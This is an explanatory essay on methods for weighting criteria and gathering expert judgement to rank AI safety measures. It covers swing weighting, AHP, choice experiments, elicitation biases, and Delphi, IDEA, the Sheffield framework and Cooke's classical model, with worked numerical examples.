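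People tend to make this correction too small. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports experiments in which people weighted criteria whose ranges varied. With both methods tested, they adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. If the team in the example raised the risk swing only to 120, A would come first again but B would stay ahead of C. The team would need a value above 128 to restore the full order.

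A team can avoid this problem by fixing the ends of each scale before anyone looks at the options. The Government Analysis Function calls a scale fixed this way "global" and one that runs from the worst option to the best "local". On the original 0–100 scales, the team's judgements imply weights of about 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13, and the totals are 69 for A, 62 for C and 56 for B. Adding D changes neither the weights nor these totals. The UK government's light-touch procedure uses local scales, which are quicker to set up, so a team that follows it should repeat the weighting whenever a new option extends the range of a scale.

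### Weights from an order alone

A team that can't agree on numbers may still agree on which swing matters most, which comes second and so on. Several formulas turn such an order into weights. The best known is the rank-order centroid. The criterion in position k out of n gets

wₖ = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

With three criteria, the first gets ⅓ × (1 + ½ + ⅓) = 0.611, the second ⅓ × (½ + ⅓) = 0.278 and the third ⅓ × ⅓ = 0.111. Each figure is the criterion's average weight across all the sets of weights that fit the order. The formula therefore assumes that the team's order is right and that nothing else the team knows makes one set more likely than another.

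Three other formulas make different assumptions. The rank sum is the 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 rule that McClelland suggested. The rank reciprocal makes weights proportional to 1, ½ and ⅓. The sum reciprocal combines the two by adding 1/k to (n + 1 − k)/n and rescaling. The table applies all four formulas to A, B and C, with the swings in the same order as before.

| Method | Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
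| Swing weighting | 0.625, 0.250, 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.483 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.611, 0.278, 0.111 | 0.611 | 0.389 | 0.481 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.545, 0.273, 0.182 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.522, 0.304, 0.174 | 0.522 | 0.478 | 0.449 |
| Rank sum | 0.500, 0.333, 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.444 |

The team gave the same answer both times, but A wins comfortably under the centroid and only ties with B under the rank sum. Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, compared these and other formulas and found that the sum reciprocal was the most robust of those that use only the order of the criteria. Formulas that also use the size of the gaps between criteria did better still, so if people can say that the first swing is much bigger than the second, the team should record that.

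A group can often rank the swings in minutes, but ranking discards their sizes, which the team needs to deal with a case like D. D makes the swing in risk reduction larger, but that swing was already ranked first, so the centroid weights stay the same. On local scales, B would then total 0.660 and beat A's 0.611, and the team would have no number to revise. Rank-based weights are therefore much safer on fixed scales.

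### Pairwise comparisons

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, breaks the weighting into comparisons of two criteria at a time. People say how many times more important one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose the team says that risk reduction is 3 times as important as feasibility and 5 times as important as speed, and that feasibility is twice as important as speed. With three criteria, each weight is the cube root of the product of that criterion's three comparisons (including the 1 for itself), scaled so that the weights sum to 1. For risk reduction, the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5 is 2.47. After scaling, the weights are 0.648 for risk reduction, 0.230 for feasibility and 0.122 for speed.

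The team's answers don't quite agree. It rated risk reduction 3 times as important as feasibility, and feasibility twice as important as speed, which implies that risk reduction is 6 times as important as speed, but the team said 5. AHP measures such contradictions with a consistency index, (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of comparisons and equals n if the answers fit together perfectly. Dividing this index by the average index for random answers gives the consistency ratio. By convention, a team should review its answers if the ratio is above 0.1. Here it is about 0.003. If the team had instead called risk reduction and speed equally important, with its other two answers unchanged, the ratio would have been about 0.3.

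This check is useful, and the simplest form of swing weighting has no equivalent. But comparing every pair takes n(n − 1) ÷ 2 judgements, or 45 for ten criteria. Consistent answers can also be meaningless if nobody stated the ranges. The Government Analysis Function notes that standard AHP doesn't support swing weighting, and that its tolerance of inconsistent preferences can have unpredictable consequences. A team could fix the first problem by comparing pairs of swings instead of pairs of criteria.

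Critics of AHP object most to what happens when the list of options changes. In its original form, AHP also compares the options in pairs and gives each a share of every criterion, with the shares adding up to 1. Suppose the team's comparisons match the ratios of the original scores. On risk reduction, A, B and C get 90/200, 40/200 and 70/200, and the weights above give totals of 0.357 for A, 0.327 for C and 0.316 for B. Now suppose two more organisations propose schemes identical to A. The three copies have to split A's strong criterion between them, so each copy's total falls by more than B's.

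| Options compared | A (each copy) | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.357 | 0.316 | 0.327 | A, C, B |
| One copy of A added | 0.256 | 0.247 | 0.241 | A, B, C |
| Two copies of A added | 0.201 | 0.205 | 0.193 | B, A, C |

Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published an example of this kind in 1983, and analysts have argued about it since. Critics consider the reversal a plain defect, since a second proposal for the same audit has no bearing on whether the first is better than B. Saaty and other defenders replied that copies can matter, because people sometimes value a thing less when there is more of it. People do value some things this way, but a team that values variety can make it a criterion or choose a portfolio, so that readers can see what it did. Later versions of AHP include an "ideal" mode that divides each score by the best option's score instead of by the sum of the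 scores, so copies have no effect.

Adding D caused a similar reversal under swing weighting on local scales. But because a swing weight refers to a stated range, the team could work out how much to change it, which they could not do with a statement that risk reduction is "3 times as important" as feasibility.

### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, researchers describe pairs of imaginary measures and ask each person which one they would choose, without asking how important each criterion is. They vary how the measures perform on each criterion from pair to pair. One question might pair a measure that prevents 60% of incidents and takes 24 months with one that prevents 50% and takes 14 months. If people split evenly on that pair, saving ten months is worth about as much to them as preventing another ten percentage points of incidents, which is the same trade-off the team above reached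 by matching.

With enough answers, a statistical model can estimate all the weights together. A common one is the logit model, in which the probability of choosing X over Y is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(V(X) − V(Y)))

where V is the weighted total for each measure. The model finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely. It assumes that people compare the options on all the criteria shown, and do not simply pick the one with the best figure in the first line.

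The method suits the general public, because choosing between two descriptions is easier than rating swings. But it usually needs a large sample, a careful design and a statistician, whereas swing weighting needs a facilitator and a meeting. The UK government advises allowing at least half a day for anything beyond the simplest exercise. The levels also have to mean something to respondents. Most people have some idea what ten months is worth, but few can picture a fall in the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.5%.

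The choice of method can change the ranking. In *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, Kujawski applied several widely used models to the women's figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics and found that they could produce conflicting rankings from the same information. A team should therefore choose its method before it sees which safety measure each method favours.

### How the questions distort the answers

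Even with a sound method, people's answers depend on how the analyst lays out the criteria. A common distortion is equalising bias, the tendency to give different criteria the same weight. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested for it with 146 university students who weighted criteria for choosing a form of public transport. They compared five methods, including AHP, swing weighting and dividing up a fixed number of points, and presented the criteria either as a flat list or in groups. AHP and the best-worst method, which compares every criterion with the most and the least important one, showed less bias than the other three. Grouping the criteria reduced the bias in all five methods, though by different amounts.

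This is some evidence against British guidance, which recommends swing weighting, but it is not conclusive because more widely spread weights are not necessarily more accurate. A scale from 1 to 9 spreads answers out whatever people believe. Better evidence comes from tasks where the right weights are known. According to Sun and colleagues, an earlier experiment of this type found that swing weighting gave too much weight to less important criteria and too little to more important ones.

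A second distortion is splitting bias. In the previous section, splitting risk reduction into three columns automatically raised its share of an unweighted total. People who set weights deliberately make a milder version of the same error. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weight three objectives broken down into three to six criteria. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives spelled out in more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, but somewhat less with those that inferred weights from judgements of whole options, as choice experiments do. The researchers explain the bias by saying that criteria described in more detail come to mind more easily.

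*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers an explanation that covers both biases. It supposes that people start by dividing the weight equally among the criteria in front of them and then adjust towards their real preferences, but not far enough. In the A, B, C example, suppose the team's real weight for risk reduction is 0.625 and it gets only halfway there from an equal split:

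| Criteria shown to the team | Starting weight on risk reduction | Weight after adjusting halfway | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction, feasibility, speed | 0.333 | 0.479 | B |
| Three kinds of risk reduction, feasibility, speed | 0.600 | 0.613 | A |
| Risk reduction, three kinds of feasibility, speed | 0.200 | 0.413 | B |

The halfway figure is invented, but it shows how a team's list of criteria can determine the result even when the team uses swing weighting.

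The usual remedy is to weight in two stages. The team first compares the three kinds of risk reduction with each other, then compares risk reduction as a whole with feasibility and speed, and multiplies the two weights. If preventing accidents gets 0.5 of the weight within risk reduction, and risk reduction as a whole gets 0.625, the overall weight of preventing accidents is 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125. To keep the second stage tied to real amounts, the Government Analysis Function has people compare the largest swing from each group. But *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) cites earlier experiments suggesting that a criterion gets more weight if it appears higher in the hierarchy. A cautious team would weight the criteria under two different groupings and investigate any large differences in the weights.

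The trade-off procedure can also produce inconsistent weights. Sun and colleagues gave 336 people a choice of apartments that differed in rent (€600 to €1,500 a month), distance to work (5 to 15 km) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 metres). Each person answered matching questions against the criterion they considered most important, then again against the one they considered least important. The two sets of questions gave different weights, whereas consistent answers would have given the same weights both times.

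| Criterion, by each person's own ranking | Matching against the most important | Matching against the least important |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 |

The researchers attribute the gap to anchoring, in which people start from the worst level and stop adjusting too soon. The average differences are modest, and both sets of weights rank A above C and C above B. But for one person, the middle criterion's weight differed by about 0.66 between the two sets. Sun and colleagues recommend asking both kinds of question and combining the answers, which gave weights between the two for the most important and middle criteria. A compromise between two distorted answers will fall between them, and nobody knows these people's true weights, so the study doesn't prove that the combined weights are closer to the true ones. Asking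 both ways does identify the people whose answers are unstable.

### Whose weights?

Even if every bias were removed, someone would still have to decide whose preferences to measure. The Department for Communities and Local Government says they could be those of experts, ministers, senior officials, the public, or the people the decision directly affects. It suggests that the informed preferences of people as a whole, which underlie many cost-benefit valuations, are a broadly satisfactory standard.

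In AI safety, each of these groups has a different claim. Officials are accountable for a regulator's decisions and have legal duties that limit what they may value. A private foundation is freer to use its own values because it is spending its own money. Technical experts know what a given swing would involve, but that knowledge gives their preferences no special authority. AI companies know what a measure would cost them and have a stake in the answer. The public bears much of the risk, but few people have had reason to think about these trade-offs before being asked.

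Weights also depend on whose welfare is counted. HM Treasury limits its appraisals to effects on UK residents, except that appraisals of foreign aid should also count effects on the recipient countries. An AI system may cause harm in many countries, so a British official following this rule could value the swing in risk reduction less than a foundation that counts everyone.

The Government Analysis Function suggests limiting the weighting to people with a strategic view of the whole problem. The facilitator should challenge preferences that seem to come from personal ambition by asking how they relate to the organisation's objectives. This makes sense for a department carrying out an agreed policy. But when the objectives are in dispute, restricting the group to senior staff decides the dispute in advance by excluding everyone else's views.

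Groups will often disagree, and averaging their weights can hide it. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen warn that average weights tend towards equality and do not describe individuals. (They make this point about the splitting bias experiments too, since a bias in the average need not be present in each person.) Suppose three groups assess the swings for A, B and C separately:

| Group | Swings (risk reduction, feasibility, speed) | Weights | A | B | C | Order |
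|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 100, 40, 20 | 0.625, 0.250, 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.483 | A, C, B |
| Companies | 40, 100, 60 | 0.200, 0.500, 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.347 | B, C, A |
| Public panel | 100, 20, 60 | 0.556, 0.111, 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0.437 | A, B, C |
| Average of the three | – | 0.460, 0.287, 0.253 | 0.460 | 0.540 | 0.422 | B, A, C |

Two of the three groups put A first, but B comes first in the average. The companies prefer B by 0.6, while the officials prefer A by 0.25 and the public panel by about 0.11, so the companies' preference outweighs the other two combined. A report that gave only the last row would wrongly present B as the agreed choice.

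The UK government tells facilitators to seek consensus, note any differences that remain, and test their practical effect in a sensitivity analysis. Keeping a separate row for each group makes this easy. Here, officials and the public disagree about feasibility and speed but both favour A, so the regulator doesn't need to settle that disagreement before choosing between A and B. The disagreement with the companies does affect the choice. It is about whether preventing 90% of incidents instead of 40% is worth more than the other two swings together. If the regulator then chooses A using the officials' weights, it can say so and publish the companies' row beside the officials' row.

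## How should expert judgement be gathered and combined?

A team that has agreed on weights still has to estimate how well each measure would work. In the running example, measure A's score of 90 for risk reduction meant it would prevent 90% of serious incidents. If nobody has measured this, the team has to ask experts, whose estimates go wrong in predictable ways. *Risk and expert judgment* (Burgman, 2026) lists overconfidence, anchoring on an early number, framing effects, appeals to authority and motivational bias, in which people's interests influence their estimates.

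Structured expert elicitation means gathering judgements by a fixed, recorded procedure designed to limit these biases. Delphi, IDEA, the Sheffield framework and Cooke's classical model are four common procedures. They differ mainly in whether the experts talk to each other and in how their answers are combined. Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that researchers generally agree that structured groups reduce bias but still disagree about how to combine the answers.

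### Delphi

In a Delphi study, experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s. In the AI risk study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave ratings and optional written reasons in September 2025. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons, without names, and could revise their own ratings. They did the same in November.

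Having experts answer alone first stops the earliest or loudest speaker from anchoring everyone else. Anonymity limits deference to prominent experts and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. Written reasons give a well-informed minority a chance to persuade the rest, and they expose disagreements that arose only because people read a question differently.

Agreement in the last round can still be misleading. People may drift towards the middle without learning anything, and those who disagree most may drop out. In Saeri and colleagues' study, 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. The researchers also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. A Delphi study should therefore report how many people changed their answers, what reasons they gave, and whether those who dropped out had answered differently from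 those who stayed.

### IDEA

In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts study the question and answer it privately, discuss the group's answers, then answer privately again. The analyst combines the second set of answers. Discussion lets experts correct mistakes and share evidence faster than they could in writing, and because the second answers are also private, nobody has to agree with the group in public.

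For each quantity, the protocol asks four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

People who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it and set too narrow a range, so experts give their range first. The fourth question lets experts state their own confidence, which many find easier than giving a range for a confidence level someone else chose.

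The analyst then has to convert the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is that audits would prevent 20% of serious incidents, and the expert is 60% confident that the true figure is between 10% and 40%. To get a 90% range, the usual rule multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5. The lower end becomes 20 − (10 × 1.5) = 5%, and the upper end becomes 20 + (20 × 1.5) = 50%. This is a rough convention, and it can produce impossible values, such as a negative percentage, which the analyst has to replace with the nearest possible value.

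Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapted IDEA to cyberattacks that use AI. They ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest an AI system can solve, then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that system is to develop a given type of malware. Experts repeat this for about five levels of capability. Because many specialists have little practice with probabilities, the researchers give them short calibration exercises and bring in superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, to question their reasoning. A single risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

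### The Sheffield framework

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield framework for small groups that need to agree on one probability distribution. Before the meeting, the experts receive a dossier of the evidence, so that they don't rely only on the cases they happen to remember. Each then privately judges the plausible limits, the median and usually the quartiles. (The true value is equally likely to fall above or below the median, and the quartiles split each half in two again.)

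A facilitator shows the group each expert's probability distribution and asks the experts to explain the differences. The group then considers what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This makes it easier for people to give weight to a view they don't share, because nobody has to abandon their own opinion. The facilitator fits a curve to the group's answer and reads out some of its implications, such as "this gives a one in twenty chance that audits prevent more than half of incidents". If an implication sounds wrong to the group, they adjust the curve.

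The result depends heavily on the facilitator, who has to stop senior people from dominating even though participants aren't anonymous. The final curve can also hide disagreement. If half the group thinks audits would prevent about 5% of incidents and the other half thinks about 60%, a smooth curve centred on 30% describes nobody's view. A team should keep each expert's private distribution alongside the agreed one.

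### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the classical model in the 1980s to test experts before weighting their answers. Besides the real questions, experts answer calibration questions from their own field, whose answers they don't know but the analyst knows or will learn. For each question, they usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, the true value should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and 50th 45% of the time, between the 50th and 95th 45% of the time, and above the 95th 5% of the time.

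The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would do at least this badly by chance:

calibration = P( χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ) )

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ are the four expected shares, sᵢ are the shares that actually occurred, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and the true value falls below the 90% range three times, above it three times, and inside it four times, twice on each side of the median. The score is about 0.002. If the true value falls outside the range only once, and the other nine split four and five around the median, the score is 0.68.

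The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with an even spread over the plausible values. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% ranges. An expert's weight is then

weight ∝ calibration × information, or 0 if calibration is below the cut-off.

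Suppose three experts estimate what percentage of serious incidents measure A would prevent, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3 | 0.003 | 0 | 95% |

The first two products add up to 0.65, so the weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.65 = 0.77 and 0.15 ÷ 0.65 = 0.23. The cut-off hardly matters in this case, because Expert 3, whose answers are very precise but usually wrong, would get less than half of one per cent of the weight without it. The weights depend mostly on calibration, because calibration scores often differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a small factor.

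The panel's estimate for A is 80% with equal weights and about 71% with Cooke's weights. Under the criteria weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A needs a score of about 77 to stay ahead of C, so the choice between the two ways of combining the experts' estimates determines which measure ranks first.

Analysts normally choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the calibration questions. This can leave only one expert with any weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the best-scoring combination was identical to the best single expert in 12 of 33 studies. A regulator may find it hard to defend a decision that rests on one person's estimate, however well that person did on the calibration questions.

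### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in those 33 studies were statistically accurate, which is a good reason to test experts. But a team can accept that experts differ in accuracy and still doubt that a short test identifies the accurate ones.

Colson and Cooke found that performance weights gave better combined scores than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when tested on the same questions used to set the weights. This is a weak test because the weights were chosen to do well on those questions. Cross-validation is fairer because the analyst sets the weights with some calibration questions and judges the result on the others. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on questions not used to set the weights. Lin and Cheng,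 Eggstaff and colleagues, and Cooke then ran further tests, which Colson and Cooke review.

| Test | Data | Questions held back | Result for performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 studies | one at a time | better in 9, not statistically significant |
| Lin and Cheng, 2008 | 28 studies | one at a time | significantly better |
| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | 40 studies | one at a time | no significant difference |
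| Cooke | 13 panels | half, each way | better in 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 studies | every possible split | significantly better |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 studies | 20% | better in 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 studies | 20% | better in 42 |

These tests overlap because the 49 studies in the last row include the 33 above it. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins in 33 would be about 0.001, and the chance of at least 42 in 49 would be about 0.0000002.

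Cooke argues that holding back one question at a time is unfair to his method, and a coin example shows why. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, so the combined probability is 0.5. If the analyst holds back one tail, the remaining tosses contain an extra head, and the first expert gets four times as much weight as the second. The combined probability of heads rises to 0.68, which leaves only 0.32 for the tail. Holding back a head likewise leaves only 0.32 for that head. Over ten tosses, this makes the combined forecast look about a hundred times worse than it is.

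Even in the tests that favour performance weights, their advantage comes from narrower ranges. On questions held back from the 49 studies, performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights, with an average calibration score of 0.43 compared with 0.54, but their distributions were considerably more informative. This trade-off may be acceptable when estimating the cost of an audit. A team worried about rare disasters might prefer equal weights, because a range that is slightly too wide does less damage than one that leaves out the disaster.

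Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that weighting experts' judgements unequally was unlikely to bring significant benefits because expertise is so difficult to measure reliably. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replied that their evaluation had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence would settle the matter.

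Cooke and colleagues later tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. For each of the 49 studies, they shuffled the answers at random among the panel members 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

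This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at questions like those in the test. It doesn't show that the same experts are better at the real questions, whose answers analysts rarely see. The largest studies in the table also come from the method's inventor and his collaborators, though the data are public, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

Clemen also questioned whether the scoring gives experts a reason to answer each question honestly. In a ten-question test, an expert whose 90% ranges contain every answer, with the answers split evenly around the medians, scores 0.55, while an expert with one miss scores 0.68. Someone sure of nine answers could therefore gain by deliberately giving a wrong range for the tenth. Cooke's score rewards honesty in the long run, but ten questions are too few to count as the long run. In practice the trick is hard to use,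 since experts seldom know which of their answers are right.

### What to average

Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges don't overlap, one running from 0 to 1 and the other from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as the originals but very unlikely according to both experts. Averaging the probabilities instead spreads the result between 0 and 11 and preserves the disagreement.

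Analysts often average the ends anyway because it is easier, and some statisticians recommend it. In Colson and Cooke's review, distributions made this way failed a standard test of accuracy in 18 of the 33 studies. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem with a simulation in which each run uses the answers of one randomly drawn expert. Every expert is equally likely to be drawn, so this is equal weighting, but it keeps each person's beliefs together. For example, if an expert expects both more attackers and more successful attacks, any run that draws that expert uses both estimates.

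Combining whole distributions also improves single estimates. In one study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200. Across 570 predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times as large as with equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times as large as with performance-weighted ones. The error with equal weights was therefore only about 13% larger than with performance weights. Most of the gain came from asking for ranges and combining them as distributions, which any team can do without testing its experts.

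For rare events, the type of average matters even more. If three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the mean is 7%, the median is 1% and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three multiplied together) is 1.3%. The highest estimate accounts for about 95% of the mean. That may be appropriate, since a decision about catastrophes should take a credible warning seriously. But a reader who sees only "7%" can't tell that two of the three experts thought the chance was 1% or less.

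### Writing the questions

"How effective would third-party audits be, from 1 to 5?" is a poor question because two experts can give the same answer and mean different things. A better version might be:

*Suppose that from January 2028 the law requires an outside audit before the release of any AI model above a stated size. Compared with the same world without that law, what percentage of incidents causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage would it prevent by the end of 2032?*

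This version states the measure, the comparison, the outcome and the dates. A question still needs work if someone who knew everything about both worlds would have to ask what it means. Cooke and colleagues similarly suggest describing an experiment that would settle the question, even if nobody could carry it out.

Details in a question can also influence the answer. Saeri and colleagues asked about a future with "pragmatic" and "cost-effective" mitigations but said little more, because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would become an anchor. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies as a result. A study that ranks measures has to specify each one, because experts are judging the measures themselves. The descriptions can be complete without suggesting how well the measures would work.

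Scales need the same care. After a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for a "catastrophic" financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some existing harms exceeded the lower figure. They left the upper limit for "severe" losses at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither category.

Breaking a hard question into parts can make it easier to answer. Murray and colleagues estimate yearly losses by multiplying the number of attacking groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. With 20 groups, 10 attempts each, a 5% success rate and $2 million of damage per success, the expected loss is $20 million a year. A measure that halves the success rate saves $10 million a year, but if it also leads attackers to try twice as often, it saves nothing. An expert asked only for an overall score might not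 consider that effect.

Murray and colleagues warn that breaking an attack into very fine steps will miss routes to success that experts would have allowed for in an overall estimate. Experts may also imagine different routes for different steps, so that the combined estimate describes no plausible attack. A team can ask for an overall estimate as well, and investigate if it is far from the product of the estimates for each step.

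Questions of fact and value should go in separate parts of the questionnaire. A question about a measure's "priority" mixes the two.

Each estimate should also come with a short written reason. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with reasons attached, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. A test of one person is weak evidence, but it suggests that written reasons help reviewers avoid anchoring on the numbers they are shown. Reasons also help the team find which estimates to revisit when a study turns out to be wrong.

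### Choosing the panel

A broad survey can show what a field believes, but a small panel that works through the evidence is usually better for producing an estimate. The 33 studies in Colson and Cooke's review each used 4 to 21 experts. Cooke and colleagues advise against sending a questionnaire to a long list of experts and relying on whoever replies.

Saeri and colleagues sought a broad range of experts, requiring either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and others came through open nominations and professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. When experts rank safety measures, the danger is that people volunteer to judge the ones they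 already work on. A panel on audits should include people who have carried them out, people who would have to comply with them, and people who know how companies get around similar rules elsewhere.

Reputation is a doubtful guide to who will estimate well. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, reports that in a few studies, experts' rankings of each other were contrary to their performance, and that weights based on citations did about as well as equal weights. The evidence is sparse, but it is another reason to weight experts by a test, or equally, rather than by reputation.

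Experts should be anonymous to each other but known to the analyst, who can then record conflicts of interest. If each expert has a code, the team can publish individual answers and reasons without names, and readers can see whether one person largely determines the result. Saeri and colleagues say that some panel members may work for organisations with a stake in AI policy, and that anonymous, aggregated reporting limits their influence. But if many members lean the same way, the average will still shift. It is safer to ask experts about their employers, funding and any role in the measures under review, stop them from scoring measures that would pay them, and publish results with and without the remaining conflicted answers.

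Missing answers can change a ranking too. Suppose two measures are equally good, and three generous experts would score each one 70 while two strict experts would score each one 40. If all five score the first measure but the strict experts skip the second, the first averages 58 and the second ranks higher with an average of 70. Forcing everyone to answer would replace missing scores with guesses, so experts should have a "don't know" option, which Saeri and colleagues offered for some ratings. The team should then report how many experts scored each measure and check the ranking using only those who scored both.

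Unanswered questions also affect tests of calibration. An expert who answers few questions has fewer chances to fail, so the standard software for Cooke's method weakens the test for everyone to match the expert with the fewest answers. Eggstaff and colleagues instead excluded experts who hadn't answered every question.

Teams that use an AI system to fill gaps in expert judgement shouldn't count several characters played by one model as independent experts, because they are likely to share its mistakes. Murray and colleagues had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts, and its estimates from two similar benchmarks differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are correct.

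### When there are no answers to test against

The long-run effect of an AI safety measure is hard to estimate with any of these procedures, because nobody can observe the incidents it prevented. Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield framework can still produce an estimate, but they can't show that it is accurate. Cooke's model needs calibration questions whose answers become known in time to be useful.

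Near-term forecasts are the obvious substitute. AI offers many things to forecast, such as the best score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) a year from now. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

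Asking more experts of the same kind won't fix an error they all share. Suppose everyone on a panel underestimates progress by 10 points for the same reason, and each person also makes an independent error of about 15 points. Averaging 25 answers reduces the independent part to 15 ÷ √25 = 3 points, but the shared 10 points remain. Weighting experts by performance can help only if someone on the panel was closer to the truth.

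Forecasts can also mislead as test questions, because one surprise can affect many answers. Cooke's calibration score treats the questions as independent, but ten questions about ten AI benchmarks are closer to one question about the pace of AI progress. If progress is faster than expected, all ten results may land above an expert's 95th percentile. That would give a calibration score of less than one in a billion, even though the expert may have made only one mistake. A good test would mix questions about capabilities with others about laws, companies, incidents and experiments.

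Weighting experts by their performance would also require enough calibration questions. Colson and Cooke found that experts' weights were unstable when based on only a few questions. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one trial, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%.

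Skill at forecasting AI progress might help somewhat in judging safety measures. Measure A takes 24 months to have an effect and B takes 14, so someone who wrongly expects slow progress may overrate A. Good forecasters are also more likely to know when their ranges are too narrow. Colson and Cooke cite Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which selected a small group of superforecasters from more than 3,000 people based on their forecasting records and won a forecasting tournament on current events. Its success supports selecting people by performance, at least for further questions of the same kind.

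But predicting a benchmark score is quite different from judging whether companies would hide problems from an auditor, and it doesn't test whether someone can compare outcomes with and without a safety measure. Experts may also err in different directions on different questions. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. If those probabilities turn out to be too high, the same experts could underestimate AI capabilities and overestimate the risk of catastrophe, so no single correction would fix both errors.

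Some test questions come closer to the real task:

| Test question | When the answer arrives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| What will the best score on this benchmark be in a year? | 12 months | Forecasting capabilities |
| How many incidents will companies report in the first year of a new duty? | 12 months | Forecasting compliance |
| By how much will a new filter reduce successful attacks in a planned trial? | A few months | Judging a measure's effect |
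| By how much did a past safety rule in another industry reduce accidents, according to a study the panel hasn't seen? | Immediately | Judging a measure's effect |

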